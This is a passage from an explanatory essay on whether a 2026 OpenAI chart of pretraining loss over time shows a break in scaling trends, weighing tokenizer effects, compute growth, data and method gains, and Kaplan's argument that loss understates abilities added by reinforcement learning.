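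Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted 13 of these models by release date and fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. They left out another model, which had not been released.

| Period | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 |
| After the break in February 2026 | 0.156 |

The second rate is 7.1 times the first. At the second rate, loss fell by about 0.12 nats in the nine months to November. The same fall would have taken a little over five years at the first rate. By AI Impacts' method, OpenAI was therefore about four and a half years ahead of its own trend, compared with GPT-3's lead of one or two years on the Penn Treebank chart.

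The size of the bend depends on how flat the first line was. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although GPT-4.5 did better than both. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token would rise even if the model were no worse. That would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the break. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the chart's shape was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted it, but noted that OpenAI describes the test sample as small.

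### Compute on one axis, dates on the other

The January 2020 scaling laws relate loss to compute, and GPT-3's loss was close to the curve. OpenAI's 2026 chart plots loss against the calendar date, so its line bends whenever a company starts to increase its compute faster, even if every model's loss is exactly what the scaling laws predict for its compute. A bend in that line therefore doesn't show that the scaling laws held in 2020 and failed in 2026.

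A rough calculation shows how large an increase the bend would require. Anthropic's discussion of OpenAI's data puts the loss of several models from before the break at about 0.90. Suppose that loss falls as compute to the power of −0.050, as in the 2020 equation:

```
loss before the break     = 0.90
loss nine months later    = 0.90 − 0.117 = 0.783
increase in compute       = (0.90 / 0.783)^(1 / 0.050) ≈ 16 times
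```

At the old rate, compute would have needed to grow only about 1.4-fold in nine months. Sixteenfold growth in that time is fast, but GPT-3 used about 170 times as much compute as GPT-2. The true figure for 2026 could be quite different, because the exponent comes from web text and the equation ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove. Including that part would make the required increase larger.

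Raschka asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would settle the matter, but nobody outside OpenAI can draw it because the company has not published the compute behind these models.

Without it, people must rely on indirect evidence. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that the default explanation should be a delay followed by catching up. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had stored up, and used chips it already had. That resembles the overhang Andy Jones described after GPT-3, but inside a single company. gw argued only that METR should have considered this explanation, and did not claim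 to have proved it.

Even a chart against compute would be harder to interpret than the one from 2020, because OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 differ in data and design as well as compute, while the models on GPT-3's curve differed in almost nothing but compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much such changes matter by training small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, matching a 2019 result in 2025 took about 1/44 of the compute. Patel and Han compared benchmark scores because loss on any one text would have favoured the dataset most similar to it. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the gains may be larger or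 smaller for much larger models.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and less than outsiders had assumed. Better methods may therefore account for part of the fall in loss. Such improvements lower the whole curve of loss against compute, a shift the 2020 equations were not meant to predict.

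### When abilities rise and loss does not

Loss also tells a forecaster less about a finished model than it did in 2020. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the original scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December with his own company's record. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. According to Faisal, Kaplan gave these figures for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

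| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a smaller effect, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

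GPT-3 had no such later stage, so its abilities came entirely from the pre-training that lowered its loss. Someone who knew o3's exact pre-training loss and what earlier models with that loss could do would still have predicted a much weaker model.
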